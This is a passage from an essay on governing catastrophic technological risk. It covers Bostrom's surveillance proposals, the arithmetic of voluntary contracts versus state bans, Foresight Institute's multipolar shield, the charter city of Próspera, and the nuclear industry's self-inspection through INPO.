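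Nielsen imagines a planet with an atmosphere of carbon dioxide and sand made of magnesium grains, each with a thin protective coating. Carbon dioxide puts out ordinary fires, so the inhabitants would never have seen one. But burning magnesium is hot enough to take oxygen from carbon dioxide. Anyone who understood the chemistry could start a fire with a little oxygen and a strong spark, and it might spread across the planet. Nielsen has not done the detailed calculations. His example shows that a civilisation could live with such a danger without suspecting it, but not how likely it is that humans are doing so.

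He also calculates that the energy in a one-kilotonne nuclear explosion would cost only about $50,000 as electricity. Bombs are hard to get because of the special material they require, not the energy, and no law of nature guarantees that the next weapon will require such material.

Bostrom argues that most remedies are too weak, and that stopping nearly all invention would itself be a catastrophe. Secrets leak or are rediscovered, and punishment cannot deter someone who is willing to die. Even halving the number of people who want to destroy civilisation might lower the risk by only 5 or 10 per cent, because nobody knows how powerful the weapon will be. One attacker might be able to kill a million people, or ten million, or all 8 billion, and Bostrom treats each tenfold step as about equally likely. That range covers almost four steps, while halving the number of attackers offsets only a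 doubling of the weapon's power, which is less than a third of one step. On this reasoning, a voluntary agreement that removed half of the potential attackers would reduce the risk only slightly.

That leaves two remedies. One is preventive policing good enough to intercept anyone who starts preparing an attack. The other is global governance strong enough to make every state maintain such policing and to stop states from using such weapons themselves.

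As an example of such policing, Bostrom describes a "High-tech Panopticon" in which everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones. Software analyses the recordings as they arrive and sends anything suspicious to an official, who can question the wearer or dispatch police or a drone. Bostrom estimates that the system would cost about $140 per person per year, less than 1 per cent of world output. Every country would have to take part, because one that refused, even out of respect for its citizens' privacy, would endanger the rest as the neighbour endangers the town.

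Bostrom does not propose building the Panopticon. He presents his argument as one reason in favour of such powers and does not judge whether it outweighs the reasons against them. He thinks the argument's strength depends on how probable the hypothesis is. He warns that universal surveillance could protect a despot from rebellion or let an intolerant majority impose its views on everyone else, and that a world government captured by a bad ideology might never allow anyone to try a better one. As a partial safeguard, several independent parties might have to give permission before the system could operate.

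He would begin with narrower measures, such as checking the staff of certain laboratories and having a few closely monitored suppliers make DNA to order. But he thinks a full system would take many years to build, while a newly discovered danger might leave only days to respond. If so, a society that waited for the smaller disaster Brian expected could start too late.

### How many people can stay outside

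Any arrangement would have to cover almost everyone able to carry out such an attack. Suppose that a million people can make a weapon that kills millions, and that each has an independent one-in-a-million chance of using it in a given year. The chance that none of them does is 0.999999^1,000,000, or about 37 per cent, so the yearly risk of at least one attack is about 63 per cent. Bostrom writes in a note that as the number of people who can act independently grows, the chance that somebody will act approaches 100 per cent.

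Now suppose that a contract perfectly binds 99 per cent of the million. The other 10,000 create a yearly risk of about 1 per cent, which may sound tolerable, but over a century it adds up to about 63 per cent. In general, if *n* people remain free to attack and each has a yearly chance *p* of doing so, the risk over *t* years is

1 − (1 − *p*)^(*nt*), or approximately 1 − e^(−*npt*).

With *p* at one in a million, the results are:

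| Share of the million left outside | People outside | Risk in one year | Risk over a century |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1,000,000 | 63% | nearly 100% |
| 10% | 100,000 | 9.5% | nearly 100% |
| 1% | 10,000 | 1% | 63% |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 0.1% | 9.5% |
| 0.01% | 100 | 0.01% | 1% |

To keep the risk over a century down to 1 per cent, the contract could leave out only 100 people in a million.

Even this estimate overstates the contract's benefit, because it assumes that people who refuse to sign are no more likely to attack than anyone else. Someone planning an attack has a reason to refuse inspection. If each of the 10,000 outsiders is ten times as likely to attack as the average person, the yearly risk rises from 1 per cent to almost 10 per cent. If every potential attacker stays outside, the contract does not reduce the risk.

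A defender of contracts could reply that suppliers know who has not signed and can decline to sell them equipment. That would probably stop some attackers, though others would sign and then break the contract.

The same formula applies to a state ban, which binds everyone in the territory on paper but which some people evade. If 1 per cent of the million evade it, the risk is again 1 per cent a year. Let *c* be the share of capable people whom an arrangement covers, and *f* the share of those it covers but fails to stop. The leakage, meaning the share who can still attack, is then

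(1 − *c*) + *cf*.

A contract that covers 99 per cent of people and never fails leaves as many people unrestrained as a ban that covers everyone but fails with one person in a hundred. The existence of people outside the contract therefore does not prove that a state would do better. A state would do better only if its ban left fewer people unrestrained.

A private contract might work on a larger share of the people it covers than a state's restrictions would, because people who have agreed to surprise inspections may let an inspector see more than a court would let the police see. But a state covers more people, since it can also search the homes of those who refuse to agree.

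But the state has this advantage only within its borders. Suppose one country has a fifth of the million capable people and enforces a perfect ban. The 800,000 people elsewhere still create a yearly risk of 55 per cent, and a disease can cross the border. Unless the country is willing to use force abroad, it can extend the ban only by treaty, which, like the town's contract, binds only those who sign it.

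Both arrangements become less effective as the capability spreads. If 100 million people can make the weapon and a contract binds 99 per cent of them, a million remain unbound, and the yearly risk is back to 63 per cent.

The one-in-a-million figure is a guess. Attacks also may not be independent, since a first attack could inspire imitators or frighten people into taking better precautions. The comparison between a contract and a ban is more reliable than the estimate of absolute risk, because the guess affects the estimates for both in the same way.

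### A shield with many owners

The fullest proposal for a voluntary response to this threat accepts that people would have to monitor one another very closely. It is Foresight Institute's *Defend Against Physical Threats*, a chapter of *Gaming the Future* by Allison Duettmann, Mark Miller and Christine Peterson. They want to avoid both "small kills all", in which fewer and fewer people can cause greater and greater destruction, and the creation of a central power to prevent this, which then destroys civilisation.

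They propose an active shield, a network of sensors and machines that detects attacks and responds to them automatically, much as white blood cells respond to an infection. Many parties would run it, so they call it multipolar. It would work in four steps:

1. Sensors record how people use dangerous technologies and encrypt the data.
2. Software searches the encrypted data for warning signs that the parties have agreed on in advance. Unless it finds one, no human sees anything. A bomb-sniffing dog works in a similar way, since it reacts to explosives and reveals nothing else about what is in a bag.
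3. If the software finds a warning sign, robots or other machines stop the activity.
4. The parties also monitor one another. If one of them misuses its part of the shield, the others join forces to shut that part down.

William Binney, a senior official at the US National Security Agency, tried something like the second step. His prototype, ThinThread, kept data about individuals encrypted until a judge found probable cause to link them to a serious crime. The agency eventually used a system without those protections. Duettmann, Miller and Peterson think newer cryptography makes another attempt worthwhile. A zero-knowledge proof, for instance, lets someone prove a statement without revealing the information behind it. A network might use one to prove that it had searched only for the agreed signs.

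The authors admit that the shield would be very hard to build. Nuclear material is fairly easy to monitor because ordinary people have no private reason to trade in uranium. Dangerous biology is harder to monitor because it happens at the scale of molecules, in small laboratories, with equipment that has many harmless uses. The authors fear that monitoring it might leave even homes without privacy. The parties would notice if one of them used force wrongly, but a secret release of data would leave no visible sign. The software also relies entirely on sensor data, so someone could deceive the shield by fooling its sensors.

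People who never agreed to the shield would still live under it. Foresight Institute wants it to stop dangerous activity "outside and within the fabric", meaning the network. If it ignored outsiders, it would have the same gap as the town's contract. A sensor could therefore monitor the neighbour's freezer, and a machine could take his vial, even though he had signed nothing. Only the parties that run the shield would have to agree to it. At first these would probably include the United States and China, whose citizens could no more refuse it than they can refuse a tax.

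For the neighbour, the shield is much like a state restriction. It also breaks the limit Nozick set on preventive restraint, since it would stop people who had not yet decided to do anything wrong. Its one real advantage over the town's guards is privacy, because nobody breaks in or learns what an innocent neighbour keeps in his freezer.

The shield also differs from a world government in who controls the force. No party would have to trust any other, and the rest could overpower one that turned on its neighbours. Cowen's objection to protection agencies also applies here, because parties that can jointly stop a violator can also form a cartel. The authors admit to a great fear that "an active shield is itself a permanent military takeover".

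They also have no simple answer for how to get started. A country that saw a rival about to switch on its shield first might attack to avoid being at the rival's mercy. And any power able to build a shield that respects privacy could also build one that does not. They would still go ahead, because they expect that otherwise people will end up with a system that does not even claim to have internal controls.

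The authors also take some comfort from purely voluntary restraint, such as the agreement scientists made at the Asilomar conference to halt experiments with recombinant DNA. They write that if 99 per cent of people keep to voluntary safety controls, the rest of civilisation can help deal with the other 1 per cent. But if a million people have the capability, that 1 per cent is the same 10,000 people who bring the risk over a century to 63 per cent. The 99 per cent would have to stop them or limit the damage, and stopping them means using force on people who have not agreed.

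Nielsen also asks whether anyone could design "provably beneficial surveillance", which would suppress catastrophic risks while guaranteeing liberties at least as good as today's. By provable he means very strong real-world safeguards, with mathematical proofs where possible. He is surprised by how little harm Apple and Google seem to have done, given that Apple knows far more about him than the East German secret police knew about most citizens. He is also encouraged that most surveillance agencies have had little outside oversight or competition, because this leaves obvious improvements to try.

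Nielsen's notes give mixed support to a shield with many owners. He likes the idea of dividing the work among bodies with different motives, but he thinks surveillance is more of a natural monopoly than computing is. He also regards safety as roughly a public good that markets undersupply. One remedy he considers is a tax on technologies that harm outsiders, including AI, but a protection agency could not tax non-clients.

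### Whether states are the greater danger

Several of Huemer's readers raised the more radical objection that a power strong enough to stop every lone attacker would be more likely to cause a catastrophe than any of the attackers. States have already come close to causing one. In 1983 the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov ignored a warning system that had wrongly detected five American missiles. President Kennedy put the chance that the Cuban missile crisis would lead to nuclear war at between one in three and one in two. Bostrom cites an estimate that the superpowers had a less than even chance of avoiding nuclear war, although other scholars think the danger was always very low. Bostrom also grants that better control at home could make wars worse, since the bloodiest ones have depended on governments that were good at taxation, conscription and propaganda.

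A world government might end such wars, but it would create a single point of failure. Robin Hanson, who proposed that everyone should have a private backer, warns that if such a government destroyed itself, it could destroy civilisation too. When there are several powers and one destroys itself, the others can take over its resources and role. Foresight Institute also reports his best guess about the Great Filter, the unknown obstacle that may explain why no aliens have reached us. If the filter still lies ahead of humanity, he thinks it is probably the temptation to create powerful central coordination. This guess is hard to test, but his warning about a single point of failure does not depend on it.

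Duettmann, Miller and Peterson add that a world government with so much power would attract people who want to misuse it, and that others could blackmail its honest officials. Countries that expected the government to take them over might also strike first.

Maxwell Tabarrok, a writer on economics and technological progress, makes a more detailed case against Bostrom's remedies. He leaves aside the loss of freedom and argues that a global surveillance state would probably increase the risk of catastrophe. The state would have to stay in power to prevent disasters far into the future, which would give it reason to persecute dissenters, suppress inventions that might create rivals, and develop the most dangerous weapons for itself. It also might not use its power well. Governments could already tax pollution properly, but many subsidise fossil fuels and wasteful farming because small organised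 groups benefit.

A ban can also stop the wrong people. Tabarrok's example is laser enrichment of uranium, a cheaper method that is useful for both power stations and bombs. Companies that want to make reactor fuel would obey a ban, but North Korea would probably ignore it.

Tabarrok would rather have faster and freer invention. Suppose the urn contains one black ball and one white ball that is its antidote, as a vaccine is to a virus. Drawing one ball at a time gives an even chance of getting the black one first, but drawing both together always provides the antidote. He therefore wants as many people as possible inventing at once.

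Tabarrok's points about incentives are strong, and Bostrom mentions several of the same dangers himself. Tabarrok's argument about antidotes is weaker because it assumes that every black ball has one, which nobody can know. It also equates discovering a vaccine with protecting people, even though the vaccine has to reach billions of people and an attacker has to release the virus only once. He replied that the model works if "antidote" means something cheap and powerful enough to counter the danger when both arrive together, but it is uncertain whether such antidotes exist.

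The arithmetic used for outsiders also allows a rough comparison with the danger from governments. If each of the nine nuclear governments has a one-in-a-thousand chance per year of starting a catastrophe, together they create a risk of about 0.9 per cent a year and 59 per cent over a century, nearly the same as the 10,000 outsiders. A surveillance state that stopped all those outsiders would remove a risk of 1 per cent a year, so people would be safer without it if its own chance of causing an equal catastrophe were more than 1 per cent a year. But if a million people could attack and nothing restrained them, the yearly risk would be 63 per cent, and even a fairly dangerous government would be safer than none.

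Huemer's two essays are compatible on this view, because governments may well be the greater danger while only they can destroy a city, but individuals may become more dangerous once many of them can too. Abolishing states would remove the danger governments pose only if nobody replaced their arsenals, but Newhard wants private agencies to build their own atomic bombs.

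## Voluntary communities and the charter city of Próspera

Huemer and Bostrom worry about weapons that could kill millions, but most people who want looser rules want them for something less alarming, such as an untested drug. For these cases, libertarians propose that people who disagree about risk live apart, which is simpler than monitoring everybody. Cautious people could found towns that ban experimental medicine, and people more willing to take risks could found towns that allow it, so neither group would have to persuade the other.

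Nozick, Hoppe and the psychiatrist Scott Alexander have each described a world of voluntary communities. They disagree about how much power a higher authority should have over the communities, which matters most when one community's experiments endanger another. Próspera, a private city in Honduras, shows how part of the idea has worked in practice.

### Nozick's framework for utopia

The last chapter of *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* begins with a thought experiment in which each person imagines a world to live in, and everyone in that world may leave it for a world of their own. Nozick uses "association" for a world that people are free to leave and "east-berlin" for one that some of them are not allowed to leave. An association is stable only if no group of its members would do better by themselves. Nobody could run a stable association in which he exploited everyone else, because the others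 would leave together and form one without him.

By the same reasoning, an association admits a newcomer only if its members gain at least as much from him as they give up to get him. A town afraid of pathogens would turn away the man with the vial. In the thought experiment, excluding him solves the problem because one association can affect another only by attracting its members. But real communities, as Nozick recognises, "impinge upon one another", and the man could settle across the road and still endanger the town.

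Sorting can make this kind of danger worse. Suppose 50 researchers want to study a pathogen. The work is worth $5 million a year to them, but each year it carries a 1 in 10,000 chance of a leak that would kill all 50 and a million people elsewhere. At Murphy's figure of $10 million per death, the expected harm is $50,000 a year to the researchers and $1 billion a year to everyone else. Other residents of a mixed town would object, but if the researchers have a town of their own, they gain a net $4.95 million a year and no one with a say in its rules has a reason to stop them.

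Nozick calls the real-world version of his model the framework, a society of many communities that people may join if admitted and leave if they wish. A community may impose rules on its members that he would not allow a state to impose, such as limits on which books may circulate or compulsory income sharing. The town's inspection clause is therefore acceptable within the town.

A central authority would enforce the framework, mainly by stopping communities from invading others and seizing people or property. It would also settle conflicts that they could not settle peacefully, and protect each person's right to leave. Nozick does not say who would choose this authority or keep it under control, because he has nothing special to add to the literature on federations and checks and balances.

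The authority could treat a laboratory leak as a conflict between communities, even though it is neither an invasion nor a seizure. To act before a leak, it would need Nozick's general account of risk, which has no settled threshold. Nozick considers the framework equivalent to the minimal state, so a community that rejected the authority would presumably be in the same position as his independents. The authority could forbid it to endanger others and would owe it compensation for any disadvantage. Natural Rights Libertarian's *Has Nozick Failed to Give Us Utopia?* reports that the political theorist Chandran Kukathas denies this equivalence. Pathogens are one reason to agree with him, since an authority that inspected laboratories in every community would be doing much more than a minimal state does.

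### Covenants and the Archipelago

Hoppe wants no authority above the communities. In *Democracy: The God That Failed* (2001), he describes covenant communities, in which landowners agree on rules for a settlement and anyone who later buys or rents there must accept them. A covenant may forbid almost anything, including speech in favour of ideas the settlement exists to keep out, and the members may expel people who break it.

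Because the town's rules are tied to the land, anyone who buys a house from a resident who agreed to inspections must agree to them too. But the covenant applies only on that land, so expelling someone who keeps a pathogen moves the danger elsewhere, perhaps to a place with no covenant against it. Hoppe leaves disputes between communities to insurers and arbitrators, so a community that ignored both would face a boycott. It would face force only if storing a pathogen counted as aggression, which is what the communities disagree about.

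Alexander gives the central authority far more power. In *Archipelago and Atomic Communitarianism* (2014), a wizard reveals an unsettled group of islands and offers a free ship to any group large enough to start a colony. Conservatives, social justice activists, followers of Ayn Rand and dieters who want no doughnuts at work all found communities with charters of their own. The wizard then brings them together under a government called UniGov, which has several duties:

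- It runs a military, paid for by all the communities, that stops any of them from invading another.
- It stops activities that damage other communities. Alexander's example is carbon emissions, and if an island refuses to cut them, UniGov sends the military.
- It prevents communities from pushing films, broadcasts or products on others that want to keep them out.
- It gives anyone who wants to leave a free journey, and destroys a city that tries to hold people back.
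- It makes every child attend a class about the other communities and how to reach them.

UniGov also taxes people who benefit from an expensive community and then move away to avoid paying for it. Alexander notes that Nozick proposed a similar utopia, but considers his own version liberal, even leftist, because it lets oppressed people escape.

UniGov could deal with the neighbour's vial in a way that Hoppe's insurers could not, because it has a duty to prevent harm between islands and an army to enforce its decisions. But it would still have to decide what counts as harm, and Alexander's essay explains why that is difficult. He distinguishes a strict principle of harm, which covers only violence and theft, from a loose one that also covers indirect damage to society. He fears that the loose principle brings back the endless arguments about who is harming whom, which the Archipelago is supposed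 to end by letting people live apart.

The same arguments would arise over dangerous research. Scientists can measure the carbon emissions that cross the sea, but a well-run laboratory may release nothing for fifty years. A cautious island would call the laboratory a threat, and a bolder one would dismiss the complaint as an excuse for meddling. UniGov would have to settle the matter by setting a maximum risk for every island. The islands could still differ about doughnuts, films and untested pills, but their common rule for pathogens would be a state restriction.

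### How Próspera works

Próspera lies mainly on the Caribbean island of Roatán, with more land near La Ceiba on the mainland. A private company, Honduras Próspera Inc., develops and operates it. People often call it a charter city, meaning a new city with different rules from the country around it.

Próspera's legal basis came from the Honduran state, after a conflict between Congress and the Supreme Court. PeaceLink's *Torna l’offensiva per privatizzare intere porzioni del Paese*, a critical account, traces the idea to the American economist Paul Romer. The Supreme Court ruled against a first version in October 2012. In December Congress removed four of the judges, and in January 2013 it passed a constitutional amendment that allowed Zones for Employment and Economic Development (ZEDEs, from the Spanish initials). A detailed law followed eight months later. A government-appointed committee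 was to oversee the zones.

Próspera's residents joined by choice, but the Honduran legislature granted the city its independence, on behalf of millions of Hondurans who had no individual say. Hoppe's covenant communities are supposed to rest on agreement among their members and need no such grant.

Residents sign an Agreement of Coexistence, a contract accepting Próspera's rules and its way of settling disputes. Brasil 247's *O corpo como território*, an opinion article hostile to the project, describes a system that can write its own rules for sectors such as biomedicine. A company in a regulated industry may adopt the regulations of an approved foreign country or propose its own for approval. It must also carry liability insurance, so an insurer has to judge it safe enough to cover.

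This arrangement helps experimental medicine because a clinic does not have to wait for one national regulator, and an insurer that knows the treatment may ask better questions than an official who doesn't. But the insurance is compulsory, as Hanson's private backers are, and Próspera rather than the market decides who must have it.

Arbitration in Próspera also depends less on consent than ordinary arbitration, in which arbitrators usually get their power from a contract between the two sides. Mondaq's *Arbitration In Próspera* explains that the ZEDE law required binding arbitration for all contract and property matters and gave most other matters to special courts. Próspera's charter goes further by allowing the city's default arbitrators to hear any dispute that arises from an event inside the city, unless the parties have agreed otherwise. Disputes can follow either a private, confidential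 track or a public one whose decisions set precedents, and the parties cannot always choose between them.

The charter's wording could apply to people who never signed an agreement. Suppose a fisherman from a nearby village falls ill after a laboratory leak in Próspera. The leak happened inside the city, so on a literal reading his claim would go to the city's default arbitrators. He could argue that an illness is not a matter of contract or property and that the special courts should hear his claim. He chose neither forum, and both belong to the zone where the leak happened.

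Honduras kept control of national defence and foreign relations, and its constitution and criminal law continued to apply in the zone. If a resident deliberately infected his neighbours, the threat of prison would come from Honduras, since arbitrators can award damages but cannot imprison someone who cannot pay them. Honduras would also have to deal with any other country whose citizens caught the disease, because the city had no army or foreign ministry.

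### Gene therapy on Roatán

Minicircle, an American start-up, chose Próspera for testing a gene therapy based on follistatin, a protein that promotes muscle growth. The GARM clinic on Roatán administers the treatment, which uses a plasmid, a small ring of DNA that the patient's cells read for a time without adding it to their chromosomes. GARM still sells the treatment and says in a press release that its first safety studies of the plasmid were in 2022 (GARM, 2026). It describes its site as "an innovative economic zone", presumably meaning Próspera.

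The clinic has since added other therapies, including a plasmid for VEGF, a protein that helps blood vessels grow, which it has offered for more than two years. In support, GARM cites more than 30,000 patients worldwide treated safely for critical limb ischaemia, a severe lack of blood flow to the limbs. That is some evidence about short-term safety, but people in danger of losing a leg have more reason to accept risks than healthy customers who want to live longer.

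The newest product aims to raise levels of klotho, a protein that declines with age. A second press release by GARM (2026) describes a four-day event in June 2026 with 22 attendees. They met three klotho researchers at a beach resort, and the next day participants went to the clinic for an infusion of the therapy, carried in tiny particles of fat. Staff took blood before and after the infusion to look for changes. The following day, participants gave more blood, visited a spa and had a seven-course dinner.

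An event this small can provide very little evidence about safety. Even if all 22 attendees had the infusion and none suffered a serious reaction, the true rate of such reactions could be almost 13 per cent at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. The clinic wrote both press releases to attract customers, and neither is a substitute for a published trial with a comparison group.

A defender of Próspera can accept all this and still say that adults should be free to take the risk. That argument is strong for these treatments because neither a plasmid nor a particle of fat spreads from one person to another, so the customer bears nearly all the medical risk. Outsiders may bear some costs, for instance if a patient has a bad reaction at home and a public hospital has to treat it, but skiing accidents impose similar costs.

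Participants' consent justifies much less if the treatment can spread to people who haven't agreed to it. If the infusion had contained a live virus that could pass between people, the participants could have accepted the danger for themselves, but their trip would have exposed the resort's staff, the other spa guests and everyone on the flights home. To get permission from all of those people, the clinic would have needed to know whom the participants would meet and whom those people would meet afterwards. The gene therapies on Roatán are therefore evidence that a voluntary community can experiment on its own members, but not that it can contain a transmissible agent.

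### The dispute with Honduras

Residents of Crawfish Rock, the village next to Próspera, objected to the city before anyone received gene therapy there. In 2020 they protested that nobody had consulted them properly, and PeaceLink treats this failure as a violation of an international convention on indigenous peoples. The city's contracts did not include them, but its rules and buildings would change the place where they lived.

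In 2022, under President Xiomara Castro, Congress repealed the ZEDE law, and Honduras Próspera Inc. brought a claim against Honduras at ICSID, the World Bank's centre for disputes between foreign investors and states. Reports differ on the amount. El Mostrador's *Próspera* (2026), published in June, puts it at about $10.7 billion, while La Prensa's *El futuro de las Zedes sigue pendiente de una solución legal*, from late October, says that Honduras might have to pay about $1.63 billion.

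On 20 September 2024 the Supreme Court declared the whole legal framework unconstitutional. El Heraldo's *La PGR espera que Próspera busque conciliación con el Estado de Honduras* reports that the judges were unanimous on that, but voted eight to seven to cancel the zones from the beginning. The second decision matters to anyone who relied on Próspera's rules, because the law treats a framework void from the beginning as if it had never existed.

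Companies still operate in the zones, but without the legal framework that attracted them. Erick Brimen, Próspera's chief executive, told La Prensa that Próspera had about 600 registered businesses and 3,500 jobs at its peak. He argues that the ZEDE law promised at least ten years of transition and that international agreements protect existing investments for at least fifty years. The constitutional lawyer Juan Carlos Barrientos replies that the court may annul a law retroactively, that nobody has expropriated Próspera's property, and that the investors will have to prove their losses. He accepts that a claim like Próspera's has some basis, because the investors put in their money while the law was in force.

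In September 2026 Próspera swore in a "civil prosecutor", the Honduran lawyer Alberto Hernández Franks. Infobae's *Próspera ZEDE juramenta nuevo fiscal civil en medio de la disputa jurídica* (2026) lists his powers as Próspera describes them. He may bring cases before the default arbitrators to enforce the city's rules, take part in compulsory tax collection, and oversee certain rules on life, property and public order. People usually associate such powers with a government, and members are subject to them unless they leave.

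The Honduran state took much the same view of the appointment. Its legal office filed a criminal complaint accusing Hernández Franks and Jorge Colindres, the official who had sworn him in, of treason and usurping public functions. El Heraldo's *PGR acusa a dos figuras de ZEDE Próspera por traición* reports the office's view that no private body may exercise public authority on Honduran territory. The complaint asks prosecutors to investigate and does not establish that either man committed a crime.

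Próspera responded on 22 September by offering talks (El Heraldo, *Próspera propone diálogo con instituciones hondureñas tras denuncia de la PGR*, 2026). The talks would first establish which rules now apply to the investment and then seek a friendly settlement. The state's chief lawyer, Dagoberto Aspra, later said he was willing to listen but would enforce the court's ruling. The two sides had not settled by the end of October.

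Uncertainty about which rules apply is itself dangerous. If the company and the state cannot agree on which laws govern the zone, patients cannot be sure which safety rules bind their clinics, villagers cannot be sure which court would hear their complaints, and insurers would find it harder to price policies. Honduras bears much of the blame, since it invited investors under one law and then cancelled it. But a voluntary community that depends on a state's permission will always face the risk that voters change their minds.

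### Exit, reputation, insurance and treaties

Defenders of voluntary communities most often reply to these problems by pointing to exit, meaning that people who dislike a community's rules can leave. Exit gives a community reason to treat its members well, since it loses their work and fees if they go.

Nozick observes that "If you don't like it here, don't join" is more convincing than "If you don't like it here, leave", because a person who has spent decades in a place has friends and roots there. He suggests that members insist on a contract that compensates them if the community changes its rules, and use the money to move. Alexander points out that Americans can move fairly easily to any of fifty states, and some to Canada, but very few move for political reasons. He concludes that the Archipelago is not a practical solution, though he would like the world to become a little more like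 it.

The right to leave also protects members better than neighbours. The residents of Crawfish Rock could avoid a danger from Próspera only by giving up their own homes, and a transmissible disease might still reach them. The same right that protects people from bad rules also helps the most careless firms avoid good ones, since a laboratory that dislikes its community's inspections can move somewhere with weaker ones.

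Reputation is a better safeguard for Próspera than for a private individual. The city needs investors, tourists and patients, and a single scandal over a death could drive them all away, so it has a strong reason to prevent accidents that people would notice and trace. It has less reason to prevent harms that appear years later or in another country, and it would be tempted to keep quiet about a small leak.

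Compulsory insurance can reduce risk before an accident happens, but every policy has a limit. If a policy pays at most $10 million, Murphy's price for one death, a leak that kills a million people costs the insurer no more than a leak that kills one. The insurer therefore has no financial reason to ask how far the disease would spread. For a gene therapy that cannot spread, a policy of realistic size could cover the patients quite well.

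The remaining option is treaties between communities. Neighbouring communities could agree to inspect one another's laboratories, warn one another of leaks and refuse to trade with a community that breaks the rules. PeaceLink counts only three zones that ever operated in Honduras, and three communities could probably reach such an agreement easily. Thousands of communities would find it much harder, and a few that refused to sign could attract the laboratories the others had banned.

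Próspera's claim also relies on treaties, but these are between Honduras and other states, and if Próspera wins, the Honduran treasury will have to pay. Honduras left ICSID in August 2024 and signed its convention again in March 2026, but La Prensa's *Conciliación, una opción para Honduras ante las demandas millonarias en el Ciadi* notes that leaving did not stop the cases already under way. Communities could likewise make a treaty harder to abandon by agreeing that inspections would continue for ten years after a member withdrew. A community that had never joined would still not be bound, and if it kept the pathogen and refused every visitor, the others would need something like UniGov's army.

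## Mutual insurance and peer inspection among nuclear power companies

American nuclear power companies do much of what a treaty between cautious communities would require. They inspect one another's plants, grade what they find, and pressure any company that falls behind. They are probably the strongest real example of private firms policing one another over a risk that could harm large numbers of outsiders.

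### Three Mile Island

The companies began doing this because part of a reactor core melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in March 1979. Nobody died, but the clean-up took twelve years and cost nearly $1 billion, according to Bradley's *Nuclear Power* (2026), a free-market history of the industry.

The accident also frightened the owners of every other reactor. Electricity can be made from coal or gas, so the public could turn against nuclear power without giving up electricity. *A Comparison of Government Regulation of Risk* (Taylor and Wolak, 2012) quotes Walter McCarthy, the head of Detroit Edison, who told his fellow chief executives that "Each licensee is a hostage of every other licensee". The standard study of how the companies responded is Joseph Rees's *Hostages of Each Other* (1994).

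In December 1979 the utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), a non-profit body, to set standards and inspect every plant. They also hoped policing themselves would spare them stricter federal regulation.

The pro-nuclear writer Jack Devanney thinks insurance was the main reason, but the companies had much more to fear from losing their whole business. Under the Price-Anderson Act, the federal law on nuclear liability, reactor owners share the cost of a large accident, so in effect they insure one another. But in 1979 the law limited each owner's share to $5 million per reactor, and Three Mile Island never triggered those payments. Claims and legal costs from the accident eventually came to about $71 million, roughly half of the private insurance available at the time, according to the *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief* from the Nuclear Regulatory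 Commission (NRC), the federal safety regulator.

### Inspections, grades and premiums

INPO sends a team to each plant about every two years. The team assesses how well the staff know and do their jobs, the condition of the equipment, the procedures, and the managers. Many team members are on loan from other utilities and take ideas back to their own plants. By 2010 more than 13,000 people had served on these teams. INPO then had about 400 staff and a budget of $99 million, most of it from members' dues.

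At first INPO sent its reports to the whole industry, hoping to shame the worst plants into improving. Rees read dozens of these reports and found them carefully tactful. INPO answered to the utilities' chief executives, who were nervous about what a blunt report might do to them. INPO therefore began sending each report only to the plant's owner, which allowed the inspectors to be more candid.

INPO shamed poor performers at a private annual meeting, where its president showed the chief executives slides of everyone's grades. Companies with a grade of one received praise and a plaque. The group discussed the problems of companies with a four or a five while their executives sat uneasily. Taylor and Wolak report that one chief executive who described the meeting to Rees called it "management by embarrassment".

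This secrecy keeps people who live near a plant from seeing its grade, although they have more to lose than anyone at the meeting. In the mid-1980s, a review commissioned by the industry recommended publicly naming the best and worst plants, and the companies accepted everything in the review except that. INPO also fought the consumer campaigner Ralph Nader in court for nine years to keep its reports private, and won in 1993. Rees could study them only because the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federally owned utility, had to release its copies.

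A poor grade also costs money. After the Three Mile Island accident, the NRC began to require insurance for stabilising and cleaning up a damaged reactor, and the minimum is now $1.06 billion per site. Only Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL) sells this cover. NEIL is a mutual insurer, owned by its policyholders, who share one another's losses. Captive International's *Nuclear power mutual's ratings affirmed* (2024) reports that NEIL insures essentially all the property of American nuclear utilities.

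James Ellis, then INPO's chief executive, told a federal commission in 2010 that NEIL insures only INPO members and considers INPO's grades when it sets premiums. Experienced operators from other plants take part in INPO's inspections, so this arrangement does much to solve Shavell's problem of an insurer that cannot tell how well a utility trains its operators.

INPO's best-known confrontation was over Peach Bottom, a Pennsylvania plant run by Philadelphia Electric. INPO's inspectors found that the managers were not enforcing standards and that the company was not supporting the necessary changes. A year later they again found serious problems. INPO's president wrote the chief executive a stern letter and met the company's leaders in private, but the next inspection still found many faults. INPO then formed a panel from the rest of the industry, whose harsh criticism led the company's directors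 to push the top managers into early retirement. The new managers made the changes INPO wanted, and the plant's safety and reliability improved.

### How much safer the plants became

American reactors have become far more reliable since 1979. The usual measure is the capacity factor, the electricity a plant generates as a share of what it could generate running constantly at full power. According to Ellis, the typical plant in the early 1980s had a capacity factor of 63 per cent and shut down automatically seven times a year. By 2010 the typical plant had a capacity factor above 91 per cent and no automatic shutdowns, and workers' total radiation exposure had fallen to about a sixth of its earlier level. Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010) gives similar figures for running time and reports that industry executives credited INPO for the improvement,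 especially the personal involvement of chief executives.

Capacity factor is an imperfect measure of safety, since a plant that keeps running may have few faults or its operators may be ignoring them. Unplanned outages are better evidence because they usually mean something has gone wrong. A 1996 statistical study by David, Maude-Griffin and Rothwell, which Taylor and Wolak cite, found that the risk of an unplanned outage fell faster after Three Mile Island than before it, and fell most at the plants that had been worst. One would expect this if INPO was pressing the worst plants to improve, though plants that have had an unusually bad run tend to improve anyway.

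INPO was not the only possible cause. Taylor and Wolak also credit mergers, which put more plants under experienced operators. The number of companies operating reactors fell from 45 in 1995 to 25 when they wrote. Some state regulators began to reward owners for higher output, and wholesale electricity markets later gave them another reason to keep their plants running.

Most of these changes came too late to explain the improvement in the 1980s, when unplanned outages fell by half, according to Bradley. But the NRC also changed its methods after Three Mile Island, and nobody has cleanly separated its effect from INPO's. INPO probably deserves much of the credit for the early gains and less for the later rise in output.

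Wholesale markets may make plants less safe. In the summer of 2011, Texas electricity prices reached $3,000 per megawatt-hour, while a nuclear plant's variable costs were about $15. At those prices a 1,000-megawatt reactor earns almost $3 million an hour, which gives its owner a strong reason to put off a shutdown for repairs.

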